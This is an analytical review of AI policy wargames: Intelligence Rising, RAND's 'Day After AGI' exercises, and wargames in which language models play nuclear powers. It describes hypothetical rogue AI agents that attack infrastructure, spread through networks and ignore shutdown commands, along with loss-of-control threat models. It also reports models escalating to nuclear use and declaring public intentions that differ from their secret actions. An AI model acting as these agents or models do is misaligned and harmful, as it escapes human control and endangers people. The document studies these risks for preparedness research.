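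Every team has a budget and scores for soft power (influence), hard power (military strength) and cyber power. It also has a stock of AI research capacity, which stands for researchers, data and computing power. The teams negotiate, and then each commits to two policy actions, which it describes in its own words, and divides its research capacity among projects. It can keep any of this secret. The facilitator resolves all the moves at once, often with dice, and describes the new state of the world. The limit of two actions forces players to prioritize, so a president who uses both to seek re-election has none left for AI.

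The technology tree shows which discoveries depend on which. It has two lanes, one for AIs that understand language and the world, and one for AIs that learn by trial and error in increasingly complex surroundings. Each lane has four levels. New technologies give their owners products and power, but also create "concerns", the designers' term for harmful side effects. If nobody deals with these, global stability falls from its starting level of 7 out of 10 and can reach 2 or 3 by the fourth turn.

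Radically transformative AI, which changes society as deeply as farming or the steam engine did, is at the top. Its two forms are AGI, which in this game means a single system that pursues goals, and "comprehensive AI services", a collection of more limited systems that together can do as much.

A team that deploys either form rolls dice to determine whether the system is safe. Earlier safety research affects the odds, though facilitators differed somewhat in how they judged it. If several teams deploy, each rolls separately, and one unsafe system means a bad ending for everyone. Suppose each system has an 80% chance of being safe. The chance of a good ending is 80% with one system, 64% with two and 51% with three. If racing also leads the teams to skimp on safety research, and each system's chance of being safe falls to 60%, the chance of a good ending with three systems is only 22%.

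A dice roll therefore determines whether the AI in this game is misaligned, after the players have made their last important decision. The AI can't bargain, hide its goals or refuse to build its successor, and the players can't catch it lying. This means nobody has to play something smarter than themselves, but the game can only show how people behave on the way to powerful AI. Unlike the committee in AI 2027, a team never has to decide what to do about an AI that behaves suspiciously.

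### One game from start to finish

The players of one online game, several of them from AI Safety Camp, published accounts of it. Gruetzemacher facilitated the game, which was probably one of the 43. Two people played the United States, and one each played China, Tencent and Alphabet.

China's player, who had played before, expected people from an AI safety course to want a happy ending even while playing hard-headed politicians, and planned to exploit this. A team wins outright if it stays three points ahead of every other team in one kind of power for a full round. China started with 5 points of cyber power to America's 4, and secretly spent its actions on getting more while publicly calling for cooperation.

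The American team wanted an international body for AI safety. After six years of game time, all four teams had accepted the Singapore Agreement, named after the voice channel where they negotiated it. The US would stop Alphabet from making AI more capable, China would do the same with Tencent, and everyone would publish their safety research. The agreement had no inspectors and did not bind the companies that the facilitator controlled, which carried on as before. An earlier draft also required China to promise not to hack anyone and to give up a point of cyber power. China's player left that line out of the next draft, and the American player signed in a hurry without noticing.

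China then came close to winning the game through its cyber power. The American team told Alphabet that it would ignore the company's research into cyber weapons, which broke the Americans' own treaty. Alphabet's player went further, reasoning that somebody was going to build AGI and that it had better be Alphabet, which had the most talent and had done the most safety research. Alphabet began the necessary research openly because the player had not understood how secret actions worked. The American team had already used both of its actions, and it didn't think of a response in the two minutes or so it had to object.

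China attacked Alphabet's headquarters with conventional weapons and its servers with cyber power. Alphabet had one unit of talent left, rolled one die for AGI, and failed. Congress would not join a new coalition led by China, and a newly elected American president retaliated with nuclear weapons. The strikes did not stop the coalition, because it was spread over too many countries, and China won through cyber power. It chose comprehensive AI services over AGI and spent years checking its safety procedures before full deployment. A roll of a ten-sided die determined that the deployment was safe, and China put the world under communist rule.

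In the middle of this story, a treaty without inspectors let a build-up stay hidden. Fear of the build-up led the treaty's sponsor to cheat, which gave the other side an excuse to attack. An author could have written this sequence, but it is valuable because the American player actually gave up cooperation for a slim chance of winning, and was disturbed afterwards to have done so that easily.

The rules and the players' mistakes shaped much of the outcome, though. A real government can take more than two actions in two years, and a real company would know how to keep a project secret. Gruetzemacher himself thought the open breach was unrealistic. The rules allowed one team to win or all to lose, but the American player wanted a version in which the teams could win together. This player also admitted to wavering between predicting what a real administration would do and playing an altruist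 who had infiltrated one. China's player suspected that real Chinese officials would think less about foreign opinion and more about their own positions at home.

### Forty-three games, mostly from memory

*Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) reviews the games that the three designers facilitated between September 2020 and July 2024, which came to almost 200 hours of play. The groups included AI companies, insurers, think tanks, students and attendees of conferences held by the effective altruism movement, many of whose members worry about AI. At least 39 of the games included players who worked in AI development or governance or were training to.

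The facilitators were supposed to fill in a form about each game after it ended, but did so for only 17 of the 43. For the study, Alexander Saeri, a specialist in drawing out expert judgement, gave each facilitator a summary of the forms they had filled in. The facilitators separately listed answers to three questions, about lessons for decision-makers, recurring behaviour, and how their own views had changed. Saeri then led a session in which they sorted the answers into groups.

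In the preprint of the same title, Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) describe Saeri as an independent party. He had not run any of the games, but he is the study's fourth author. The other three designed the game, ran it and interpreted the results, and they acknowledge that this pushes the stories in particular directions. They also disclose a financial interest. Facilitators earned a fixed fee for paid games, though they often waived it, and the preprint lists 22 paid games. In 2024 the rights to the game went to Technology Strategy Roleplay, a charity that, according to CSER's *Intelligence Rising*, dates from 2022.

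The reliance on memory is probably a bigger problem than the fees. Someone who has run twenty games will remember one that ended in nuclear war better than an uneventful one. Most results are described as happening "in most games" or "in quite a few games", without a count, so readers can't tell whether a pattern occurred in 25 games or 40.

### How the games tended to go

When research was public, the companies almost always raced each other. They spent much of their negotiating time telling both governments how important AI safety was, while putting most of their research capacity into getting ahead. They rushed to work on safety at the end or tried to get governments to pay for it.

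Theft could undo a lead. Late in the game, one side was often ahead in AI research and the other in cyber power, and the second would steal what the first had built. If this happened on the last turn, several teams could deploy it at the same time. In other games, the runner-up attacked to stop the leader, and in a few a team used nuclear weapons. The facilitators never saw a war improve a game's outcome. Wars destroyed data centres and safety research, and gave the remaining teams a reason to hurry.

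In about a third of the most recent games, China invaded Taiwan to seize its chip factories. The invasions slowed the American companies but did not stop AI development.

Governments mostly reacted to problems that had already appeared. Some players were still working on misinformation and data rules as companies neared radically transformative AI. Others took strong measures early and then lost interest. When the American presidency passed from a Democrat to a Republican, earlier agreements tended to collapse. In Axios' *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game* (March 2025), Gruetzemacher made the same point about real politics and said the prospects for responsible development were "really not looking good at the moment".

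In a few games, teams agreed on a treaty to slow AI down or develop it jointly. The facilitator then asked each party in secret whether it was complying. Cheating was harder if the teams had put effort into inspections, but usually at least one of them cheated.

The games that ended well all involved cooperation between states, which worked best when it began early, grew over several turns and included serious inspections. Stopping before the top of the technology tree to check that the AI was safe also helped, though Gruetzemacher and colleagues call this less realistic. In almost every game, some team championed AI safety, which helped but was never enough by itself. Teams occasionally did this just to gain soft power.

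The facilitators also came to think that rivals need a promise in advance that each country will keep its own form of government, whoever builds the AI first. Without one, the losing side may believe its survival is at stake and attack. The facilitators became more worried about war over AI, and more willing to accept that China might win the race, provided that Western countries stayed autonomous.

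Their change of mind about China deserves some suspicion. It rests partly on how players in the role of China behaved: they took safety seriously and were more predictable than those who played the United States. But most players came from Europe and America and were less comfortable playing China, and the facilitators doubt that even confident players portrayed it accurately. One game on the list took place in Singapore and none in China, though eight were fully remote. The responsible China in these games therefore largely reflects Western ideas about the country. The argument for guaranteeing each country's autonomy is stronger, because it follows from what a losing side would fear and does not depend on how accurately anyone played a role.

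### What never happened

No team that was ready to deploy radically transformative AI held back because of immediate safety concerns, although the facilitator had explicitly offered that choice in almost every game.

Let *p* be the chance that a team holds back in any one game. If the games are independent, the chance that it never happens in 43 games is (1 − *p*)⁴³. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

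(1 − *p*)⁴³ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/43) ≈ 6.7%

If teams held back in more than about 7% of games, a run of 43 games in which none did would be quite unlikely. That upper bound would be 26% after ten games and 95% after one. Repeated play can therefore turn an anecdote into a reasonably firm claim about the game.

The 7% bound is optimistic. Using only the 17 games that have a written form, the bound is 16%. The games were also not fully independent, since the facilitators exchanged lessons and drew many of their players from the same circles. The bound also depends on what counts as holding back. In the game with the Singapore Agreement, China spent years checking safety before full deployment. The facilitators may regard this as ordinary caution rather than a response to an immediate concern, but counting that game would raise the bound to about 11%.

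More importantly, *p* applies only to these players under these rules. Several teams often reach the top of the technology tree on the final turn. A team that waits at that point ends the session without winning, and a rival may roll the dice instead. A real company that waits might also lose its lead, but it would still exist the following year. Playing ten times as many games would lower the bound to 0.7% but would not show how much this difference matters. A few dozen games in which the teams could win together, or did not know which turn was the last, would be more informative.

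The result still deserves attention because many of the players were already worried about AI safety. One would expect them to be more cautious than real executives, but the pressure of the game overcame their caution.

### When an assumption comes back as a finding

Gruetzemacher and colleagues write that they designed the game so that companies race ahead and cause problems unless governments act first. They report that in most games companies advanced faster than governments could cope with. That result is partly a consequence of the design, and several other patterns also result from a rule or ruling.

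| Pattern | What the rules or the facilitator contributed | What the players contributed |
|---|---|---|
| Companies outpace governments | Companies race ahead by default | Governments rarely acted first |
| Nationalising AI companies is easier in China | American attempts had to pass extra checks for opposition in Congress or the courts | Chinese teams worked as one without being told to |
| Elections disrupt American policy | An election every two turns, with dice | New presidents dropped earlier agreements |
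| Several teams reach the top together | The facilitator could introduce a breakthrough from outside | Companies put most of their research capacity into getting there |

The players' choices did shape the games. Nobody made the Chinese government and Tencent sit at the same table, and a government could have regulated early. But how hard it was to regulate in time depended on numbers the designers had picked. Suppose each new level of technology brings three concerns, and dealing with each concern takes one policy action. If the companies climb a level every turn, a government with two actions per turn falls one concern further behind each time. If they climb a level every two turns, the same government has four actions for three concerns and keeps up. The facilitators would report opposite findings about government from these two games, even if the players were equally wise in both.

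The designers deliberately made AI progress faster in the game than they expected it to be in reality, because they wanted players to consider that AI might surprise them and because a shorter period kept the politics recognisable. Avin and colleagues replied to this objection in 2020. They argued that decision-makers need to prepare if AI could transform society within decades, and noted that facilitators point out the fast pace in every debrief. The later study adds that the game is primarily for teaching. The designers also found, to their "chagrin", that actual progress up to 2024 was closer to the game's pace than to their own estimates.

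This is a good defence of the pace, but the pace came from the technology tree, which the designers drew up before the 43 games began, so it doesn't show that the players behaved realistically. Other design choices have proved less accurate. The game gives the leading roles to giant companies and includes start-ups only as outside shocks, while in reality start-ups built many of the best systems. The designers had picked Microsoft mainly because of its investment in OpenAI. They also had no good way to represent companies that release their models for anyone to use.

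They would like other teams to build their own games and compare results. This is the right remedy, because a pattern that appears under different rules and facilitators is less likely to come from one team's assumptions. In the AI Futures Project's exercise, too, worried players kept racing because their rivals did. But the people who design and play these games know one another and read the same things, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

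The designers already have material for a better test of why governments acted slowly. In 2023 they added a policy tree, based on research into ways of governing advanced AI, to some games. The study of the 43 games excludes those games. If governments with the policy tree acted earlier and more effectively, then governments in the older games were slow partly because players didn't know their options. If they were just as slow, the slowness would look more like a result of the race itself.

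The game has continued to change, and by March 2025 teams could play as OpenAI or DeepSeek. A full game took four to five hours and an abbreviated one about three. Gruetzemacher told Axios that attempts to shorten it had not worked. He hoped to run it for members of the Trump administration.

The facilitators have the impression that people can change their beliefs a great deal in one session, and they announced a study with surveys and interviews to measure this. A clear effect would show that the game is an effective way to teach, but not that its lessons are correct, because the designers built a fast and dangerous race into it.

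## RAND's "Day After AGI" games: officials respond to a fixed crisis

RAND, whose social scientists ran political games in the 1950s, now runs "Day After AGI" games, in which the organisers write the crisis in advance. The players, some of them current or former officials, decide only how to respond, whereas in Intelligence Rising a crisis results from the players' choices. RAND's games are therefore partly written and partly played, and RAND uses them to find out what a government would wish it had prepared.

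The games run on RAND's Infinite Potential platform. Rich Girven of RAND counted 52 games in about a year, using nine scenarios, with more than 1,400 hours of combined play across all players. That works out to 13 or 14 players per two-hour game. According to RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games*, the number of games is now in the hundreds.

### How a game runs

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, adapted from an older RAND format. Ten to 16 people meet for two hours and don't need to prepare. In many of the games they play the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the senior officials who advise the American president in a crisis. The facilitator chairs the meeting as the National Security Advisor. Players represent the interests of their assigned office but don't have to imitate anyone who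 has held it.

The story is set 12 to 18 months in the future, in a world otherwise like today's. In the first turn, an expert briefs the players on the crisis. They ask questions, discuss options prepared by their imaginary staffs, and recommend a course of action to the president. In the second turn, the expert describes what happened next, usually a worsening of the crisis and sometimes just an unexpected development. The players respond again and then reconsider their first recommendations. Some groups also work backwards from the crisis and ask what anyone could have done earlier to prevent it or soften its effects.

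A note-taker records the discussion, paying attention to which judgements the players' decisions depended on, which capabilities they wished they had, and which "playbooks", or prepared plans, they thought someone should write. Analysts then compare the notes from several groups.

The second turn is an inject, meaning that it happens regardless of what the players recommended in the first. All the players are on the same side, and nobody plays China or the AI. No facilitator decides whether a response works, so a player who proposes cutting off an infected data centre never learns whether that would have stopped anything. However, every group faces nearly the same facts, which makes groups easier to compare than in the free-form games of Avin and colleagues. The short format also makes it possible to recruit people who would never spend five hours on the AI Futures Project's exercise.

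### A cyberattack with no known attacker

Smith and colleagues ran the Robot Insurgency scenario four times over two months, starting in spring 2025. In the first turn, an attack on self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems has killed 26 people in Los Angeles and caused disruption across the United States. Other countries report similar attacks. The government doesn't know who is responsible. The committee's options include military action and shutting down digital systems.

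A week later in the story, the government confirms that autonomous AI agents carried out the attack. They have spread through computer systems worldwide and begun to take over factories. Nobody knows their goals, and they don't communicate.

In all four games, the players' first question was essentially who had done it, because each answer called for a different response.

| Suspected attacker | Response the players favoured | China's part in it |
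|---|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and get ahead of Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait | Opponent |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition | Desirable member |
| A rogue AI | Lock down networks everywhere, as fast as possible | Partner they could hardly do without |

A government cannot easily mobilise against China and ask for its close cooperation at the same time. The players therefore looked for "no-regret" measures, which would make sense whoever the attacker was. These included strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and planning how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles.

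We can use invented numbers to work out when a government should stop there and wait. Suppose the right response to the attacker is worth 100, the wrong one is worth 0, and taking only the no-regret measures is worth 60. If the president thinks there is a probability *p* that China did it, mobilising is worth 100*p* and cooperating is worth 100 × (1 − *p*). Waiting is best if *p* is between 40% and 60%. At 50%, learning the truth immediately would raise the value from 60 to 100. At 90%, it would add only 10, because the president would mobilise anyway and probably be right.

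Players in every game wanted to shut down infected machines, but doubted that the government could do it on a large scale. It would need to know which robots and control systems are in use, who owns them, and which ones can safely go offline. Many of these machines come from foreign manufacturers. Some players thought that shutdown switches would have to be physical parts of the machines, since an attacker that had taken over the software could ignore a shutdown command. In two games, players worried about how such switches would affect security and civil rights. When players tried to decide which infrastructure to unplug first, they used the Department of Homeland Security's general list of critical sectors because they had nothing more specific.

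The players also wanted estimates of the damage their own emergency measures would do. Shutting down payment systems or the power supply to stop an AI could hurt many people even if it worked. Some players argued that defending against AI-enabled attacks would require AI, so AI research had to continue through the crisis. That is hard to do while isolating data centres, unless somebody has decided beforehand which ones to keep running.

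In the second turn, players in all four games wanted to strike back at the AI. Their ideas ranged from isolating one data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which destroy electronics over a wide area. Every group also called for international cooperation and wanted a back channel to China already in place when the crisis began.

Only one of the four groups pointed out that an AI which had spread this far would probably have compromised the telephone and computer networks. All four were relying on those networks to coordinate companies, allies and the public. Running the scenario several times brought out a problem that most groups missed. The format's weakness is that those groups could carry on with a plan that might have failed at the first phone call, because nobody was playing the AI, and such a player would have had every reason to cut the lines.

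Players disagreed most sharply about the role of ordinary people. In two games, they discussed how to speak to the public, and some wanted civilians to destroy machines that could become dangerous. Others replied that vigilantes would destroy equipment the country needed to get through the crisis. Players did not reach agreement in either game, but both groups thought the government should prepare its messages in advance.

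### Who was in the room

The phrase "officials respond" fits one of these four games much better than the others.

| Robot Insurgency game | Current or former government principals and staff | Analysts from RAND and elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 12 |
| Second | 3 | 10 |
| Third | 1 | 11 |
| Fourth | 11 | 0 |

Analysts filled 33 of the 50 places, and in the third game nine of the 12 players were junior analysts. The officials came from the military, the intelligence agencies, and departments including State, Treasury and Commerce. Some had been deputy secretaries. RAND chose people mainly for their work on AI or national security, and added others whom those people recommended.

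The mix of players matters when one of them says that no plan exists, because analysts outside government may not know about a classified plan, while someone who has run the relevant office probably would. RAND combines the groups' responses in its report, so readers can't tell whether the officials in the fourth game named the same gaps as the junior analysts in the third. If they did, the finding would be much stronger.

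RAND funded Robot Insurgency with income from its operations and gifts from donors including Open Philanthropy, Good Ventures, Longview, Founders Pledge and Jaan Tallinn. Some of these donors also fund other work on the dangers of AI. RAND states that donors have no influence over its findings, but they could still have influenced the choice of subject, since RAND started the project itself and had to find money for it.

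### From four games to several dozen

RAND has since published larger collections of games. Its report on losing control of AI covers 26 games RAND ran between June 2025 and February 2026. Each used one of five scenarios: Remote Control, Cyber Surprise, European Energy, Business and Civil Society, and Geopolitics of Energy on the Korean Peninsula. Players had to get through a period in which the public might stop accepting its institutions, the economy might become unstable, and people might lose control of AI.

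Comparing five scenarios can show which capabilities players want in different kinds of crisis, which running one scenario 26 times cannot. A capability they want in a cyberattack, an energy crisis and a crisis in Korea is a safer investment than one they want in only one scenario, which may be useful only if that scenario comes true. Smith and colleagues had planned this kind of comparison after Robot Insurgency.

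| Subject | Games | When |
|---|---|---|
| Two Moonshots | 6 | Report published October 2025 |
| Robot Insurgency | 4 | Two months from spring 2025 |
| Viral Uplift | 10 | Report published April 2026 |
| Loss of control | 26 | June 2025 to February 2026 |
| Europe | 17 | October 2025 to February 2026 |
| Societal Warfare | 7 | June 2025 to April 2026 |
| Economy and society | 26 | April 2025 to May 2026 |

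The second column adds up to 96, but some games appear in more than one report. The Business and Civil Society scenario belongs to both the loss-of-control report and the economic one. If each scenario in those two reports was played at least once, the reports could share up to 22 games and so cover as few as 30 different games rather than 52. The European report probably overlaps with the loss-of-control report too.

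*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on a game in which China announces a $200 billion programme to build AGI within twelve months. An American company then says it already has AGI and asks Washington for immediate support. The players could not tell whether the company was right. According to Girven, the six groups wanted a credible way to verify such claims, a framework for dealing with AI companies, and the ability to act fast.

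*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) instead used an accident, in which the release of a virus designed with AI causes a pandemic. The ten games had 119 participants, including senior officials and subject experts.

RAND also collected 17 games that were held in Europe or used European scenarios, and asked what Europe would need if advanced AI did serious harm. European players have more to work on with this question than in The Endgame, because a country without a leading AI company still has to keep its power stations running.

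### Unrest, unemployment and claims about the public

RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games* covers seven games about a Chinese influence campaign. In the scenario, China exploits Americans' anger about lost jobs and unsafe AI, then physically attacks AI infrastructure. The players, who included former federal officials, law students, academics and RAND researchers, again acted as the Principals Committee.

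The players had trouble telling protest, foreign influence, computer intrusion and sabotage apart quickly enough to respond. They also noticed that state and local officials might face the campaign first, without clear contact with federal agencies or much understanding of the systems under attack. Games are useful for finding such gaps because players learn who they need to call and whether they can reach them.

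RAND also lists as a finding that hostile messages succeed because their audience already distrusts the government and AI companies, not because the messages are convincing. This may well be true, but a game like this can't establish it. Nobody played the American public, and the organisers had already written that the campaign worked, so the players were explaining a fictional event. To learn why people believe propaganda, researchers would have to study people who have been exposed to it.

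A similar problem affects RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios*. In nearly all of its 26 games, players warned that AGI could put whole categories of workers out of work faster than retraining, unemployment benefits or job programmes could help them. They also feared that a few AI companies would become powerful enough to resist governments. These are informed opinions from officials, business leaders and researchers on three continents, but the players were responding to scenarios about economic disruption.

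The players' argument about taxes doesn't depend on the game. Suppose an economy produces 100, of which 60 is wages taxed at 25% and 40 is profits taxed at 15%. The government collects 15 + 6 = 21. If AI moves 20 from wages to profits, the government collects 10 + 9 = 19, just when more people need support. The economy would have to grow by about 11% to bring revenue back to where it was. Faster growth or a higher tax on profits would solve the problem, so the players found a real weakness but didn't prove that AGI would bankrupt the government.

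The participants could not decide what to do about China. Adopting AI faster might worsen unrest at home, while going slower might let China get ahead. In the AI Futures Project's exercise, players facing this dilemma can offer a deal to the person playing China and get a response, whereas a Day After group can only discuss how China might respond.

RAND recommended emergency funds that governments approve in advance and release once job losses pass a set threshold, better monitoring of the labour market, and trials of ideas such as basic income and shorter working weeks. To produce the findings, RAND used an internal AI tool to combine the notes, then reviewed the result for accuracy and completeness. This is sensible for 26 sets of notes, but a summary tends to favour what many players said and can easily lose a warning that came up once, like the one about compromised telephone networks.

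### Tsunami: leaders act before the crisis

RAND also has a game in which AGI is still being developed. *Insights from the Development and Play of Tsunami* (2025) presents a game about how AGI changes relations between states. It centers on national leaders whose countries develop AGI and bring it into their societies under economic, military and cultural pressure. The designers drew lessons about how nations might behave and about how to design games and apply them to policy.

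A Day After game can show little about how nations behave toward each other, because it starts after they have made the important choices. The Robot Insurgency players could regret that no back channel to China existed, but they could not find out whether China would have agreed to one or what it would have wanted in return. Finding that out requires players who lead different countries and have something to bargain over.

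Such a game also needs someone to decide how much power AGI gives a country and how quickly. That choice affects the result, as the designers' choice of pace did in Intelligence Rising. Day After games avoid the problem because the players' decisions have no consequences inside the game.

### Evidence about plans, not about the future

The organisers write the crisis into every Day After game, so repeating a game can't show how likely that crisis is. AI agents would attack in Robot Insurgency however many times RAND ran it. In Intelligence Rising, by contrast, the share of games that end in war gives some information about the players and the rules. Smith and colleagues call AGI hypothetical, and Girven describes the goal as "not prediction but preparedness". The scenario was set in late 2025 and early 2026, when nothing on that scale happened, but this doesn't count against a method that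 wasn't meant to predict events.

Readers can easily forget the distinction. Ya Libnan's *AI companies plot “the day after”* (2026), a reprint of an Axios story, describes executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies rehearsing for the public revolt after an AI catastrophe, most likely a cyberattack. Many people in the industry told Axios they expected a major event within six to twelve months. OpenAI's spokesperson said the company did not treat its scenarios as inevitable.

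Lawson (2026), in *The Day After 2*, replied that American debates about cybersecurity have followed this pattern for thirty years. Officials treat a catastrophe as certain, assume that the public will panic, and expect Washington to act only afterwards, unless the scenario frightens it into acting first. Journalists then report the scenario as if it were evidence of the threat. RAND has long studied the subject, and its *Strategic Information Warfare* drew on earlier exercises about attacks on electric power, money flows, air traffic, and oil and gas. The AI games use much the same kinds of targets.

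Lawson was writing about the companies, but part of his criticism also applies to RAND. Smith and colleagues expect American policy on AGI to develop mostly through crises, and players in two of their games worried about panic. But RAND does not treat the crisis as certain, and a government can reasonably plan for an event it thinks unlikely. How much it should spend depends on the event's probability, which has to come from a source other than the games.

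The games are better evidence of gaps in plans, authority and information. When a group decides to shut down a class of machines and then finds that nobody knows where they are or who may give the order, that problem exists whether or not the attack ever happens. Gruetzemacher (2026), one of the designers of Intelligence Rising, also found that very little research addresses what to do once an AI is operating outside human control. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a report by another RAND team, addresses the same problem.

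The agreement is less impressive than it looks, because RAND wrote its questions expecting to find gaps. Its note-takers listen for missing capabilities and plans, including ones the players only imply, so every game produces a list. A group that thought existing plans were adequate would have little to contribute to such a report. The lists also don't show which gaps matter most. Targeted shutdowns, backup systems and rules of engagement for AI agents all cost money, but players in a two-hour discussion can ask for one without giving up another.

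Smith and colleagues call their results an initial view. They made small changes to the scenario between runs, and they want many more runs before judging which policies are best. They also propose giving future players some of what earlier players requested, such as rapid attribution of the attack, and asking them to criticise plans written in advance. If groups that know who attacked them still can't agree on a response, attribution was not the main obstacle. The comparison would be fairer if RAND randomly assigned groups to play with or without the added tools, so that the groups with the most senior former officials did not always get them. To learn whether the response would actually work, RAND would also need someone to play the AI, or at least a facilitator who could tell players when part of their response had failed, for example because their phones no longer worked.

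## Games in which language models are the players

RAND has to find at least ten people for each of its two-hour games, and running 43 games of Intelligence Rising took almost four years. Language models can replace all of the people, including the facilitator, and finish a short game in about a minute. They could also play the AI, a role that people find hard. In most published games with language models, however, the models play countries, and researchers have mainly studied whether they start wars.

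### How Snow Globe runs a game

Computers have long been able to play games with fixed moves. In an open-ended game a player can attempt anything, and programs could not handle that until language models could read a description of a crisis and write a sensible reply. In *Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models*, Hogan and Brennen (2024) present Snow Globe, a program for such games that they built at In-Q-Tel, an investment firm that works with American intelligence agencies. They trace the two kinds of game to the dispute between RAND's mathematicians and its social scientists, and Snow Globe automates the social scientists' open-ended kind.

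A game starts with a written scenario. For each player, a program sends a language model a prompt containing the history of the game so far, a description of the character (the "persona"), and a question, usually what the player does in response. The model answers in ordinary sentences. The program then sends all the answers to another model, the facilitator, and instructs it to combine them into one account of the next month or year. The program adds this account to the history, and the next round begins.

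The players' only information about the game is its history, so organisers can create secrets by leaving different parts out of each player's copy. The facilitator can also write the opening scenario, suggest which players it needs, and prepare injects. RAND's social scientists had a committee to introduce events such as famines and sudden deaths. Snow Globe gets a similar effect by adding "Include unexpected consequences" to the facilitator's prompt. After the game, an analyst can ask the model questions about the record, such as whether anyone consulted a lawyer.

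Hogan and Brennen tried this on a dispute over a province between two invented countries, Azuristan and Crimsonia. They wrote two personas for each leader, a dove who wants to avoid war at all costs and a hawk who puts the national interest first, even if that means starting a war. Each game was a single move covering one year, and they ran every combination in the table 20 times.

| Leader of Azuristan | Leader of Crimsonia | Games with armed conflict |
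|---|---|---|
| Dove | Dove | 1 of 20 |
| Dove | Hawk | 4 of 20 |
| Hawk | Hawk | 14 of 20 |

The increase from four wars to 14 is too large to be luck, but the increase from one to four could be. If the personas made no difference and five of the 40 games in those two lower groups still ended in war, the group with one war would have one or none about 17% of the time. Hogan and Brennen warn against trusting their exact rates. The result is also less surprising than it looks, because the personas include instructions on whether the players may start a war.

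### What hundreds of runs can and can't show

Snow Globe can run an exercise about an AI failure in under a minute on an ordinary graphics card, while a small group of people needs twenty minutes or more. At that speed, researchers can change one sentence in a persona, keep everything else the same, and run another hundred games. Researchers can't do this with human groups, because even if the same group returns, its members remember the first game.

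Running a game many times reduces random error but doesn't correct a model's bias. Suppose that real leaders would go to war in 30% of crises of a given kind, while a model does so in 45%. Twenty runs would typically give an estimate of about 45%, with a margin of about 22 points either way, a range that includes the true figure. Two thousand runs would shrink the margin to about two points and exclude it. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026), analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, compare this to a butcher's scale with a thumb on it, which gives the same wrong weight however often one weighs the steak. They think that only a comparison with something outside the model can reveal the bias.

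People differ from one another, so the errors of several human groups partly cancel out, whereas copies of one model share their errors. Different models err differently, but companies train them on much of the same text, so their errors may still overlap.

### The studies of 2024

Two studies from 2024 gave language models their reputation for escalating. In the first, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had models run eight countries, each choosing from 27 kinds of action that ranged from messaging allies to launching a nuclear attack. According to Discover Magazine's *AI wargames more likely to end in nuclear attack*, the models included ChatGPT-3.5, ChatGPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2, and a single model played all the countries in each game. Games started from a neutral situation, an invasion or a cyberattack. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) reports that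 all five models Rivera and colleagues tested were prone to sudden escalation, some of it nuclear.

Having one model play every country prevents differences between models from affecting the results, but it also compounds the model's biases. If the model tends to answer threats with bigger threats, all eight countries share that tendency, so each escalation is likely to prompt another.

The second study, *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth et al., 2024), compared language models with national security experts who had played the same game. In the game, the United States and China are close to fighting in the Taiwan Strait, and the American side has a new autonomous weapon. Players first recommend how the forces may use it. They then learn that, whatever they recommended, the president set it to fire automatically and it killed Chinese people by mistake. In the second move they choose a response,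 such as deterring China, calling up reserves or invading. The two moves contain 21 yes-or-no choices. The researchers varied the weapon's accuracy, the crew's training and China's reaction. They used language models to simulate the human teams, in some runs without any discussion between the players.

The models were more aggressive than the experts, and changes in the scenario affected them strongly. Lamparth and colleagues also concluded that the models were poor at taking the players' backgrounds into account. Hogan and Brennen present their doves and hawks as evidence against this, but the two findings are compatible, because a model can follow an explicit instruction such as "Avoid war at all costs" and still fail to infer from a player's career or nationality what that player would do.

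### Twenty-one nuclear crises

Newer language models write far better arguments than the now-obsolete models of 2024, and Kenneth Payne of King's College London ran a tournament partly to find out whether they are also more peaceful. In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash each played six games against each of the others and one against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

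Two models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. One country has better technology but weaker conventional forces, and the other has a stronger army and a leader who likes risk. The countries compete over territory in one of seven crises, such as a test of an alliance or a threat to a regime's survival. Each turn, a player goes through three steps.

1. It describes the situation, its own abilities and its opponent's intentions.
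2. It predicts the opponent's next move and says how confident it is.
3. It announces a public intention and chooses a secret action, which may be something else.

Both players act at the same time. They choose from a ladder of 30 options, based on one by Herman Kahn, that runs from complete surrender to an all-out nuclear strike. Payne removed the numbers from the ladder, so the players see only a description of each option. Occasionally the program replaces a player's action with a more violent one, and only that player knows it was an accident.

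| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 12 of 14 (86%) | Never |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 9 of 14 (64%) | Twice, both through accidents |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 11 of 14 (79%) | Once, by choice |

(The last two columns count a model's game against itself twice, once for each side.)

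League and Dawson report that Payne found tactical nuclear use in 95% of the games. In Payne's own breakdown, 95% is the share of games in which both sides at least made nuclear threats or displays. Both statements can be true. His table lists 32 cases of tactical use among 42 leaders, two to a game, so at least 16 of the 21 games included tactical use, and the number could be 20, or 95%. Either way, most of these games included nuclear use, which almost never happened in the political games that people played on the model of RAND's social scientists.

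Eight of the 30 options were concessions, and no model ever chose one. The mildest action any model took was to return to the starting position, which accounted for 6.9% of choices. After a nuclear threat or strike, the opponent backed down only a quarter of the time.

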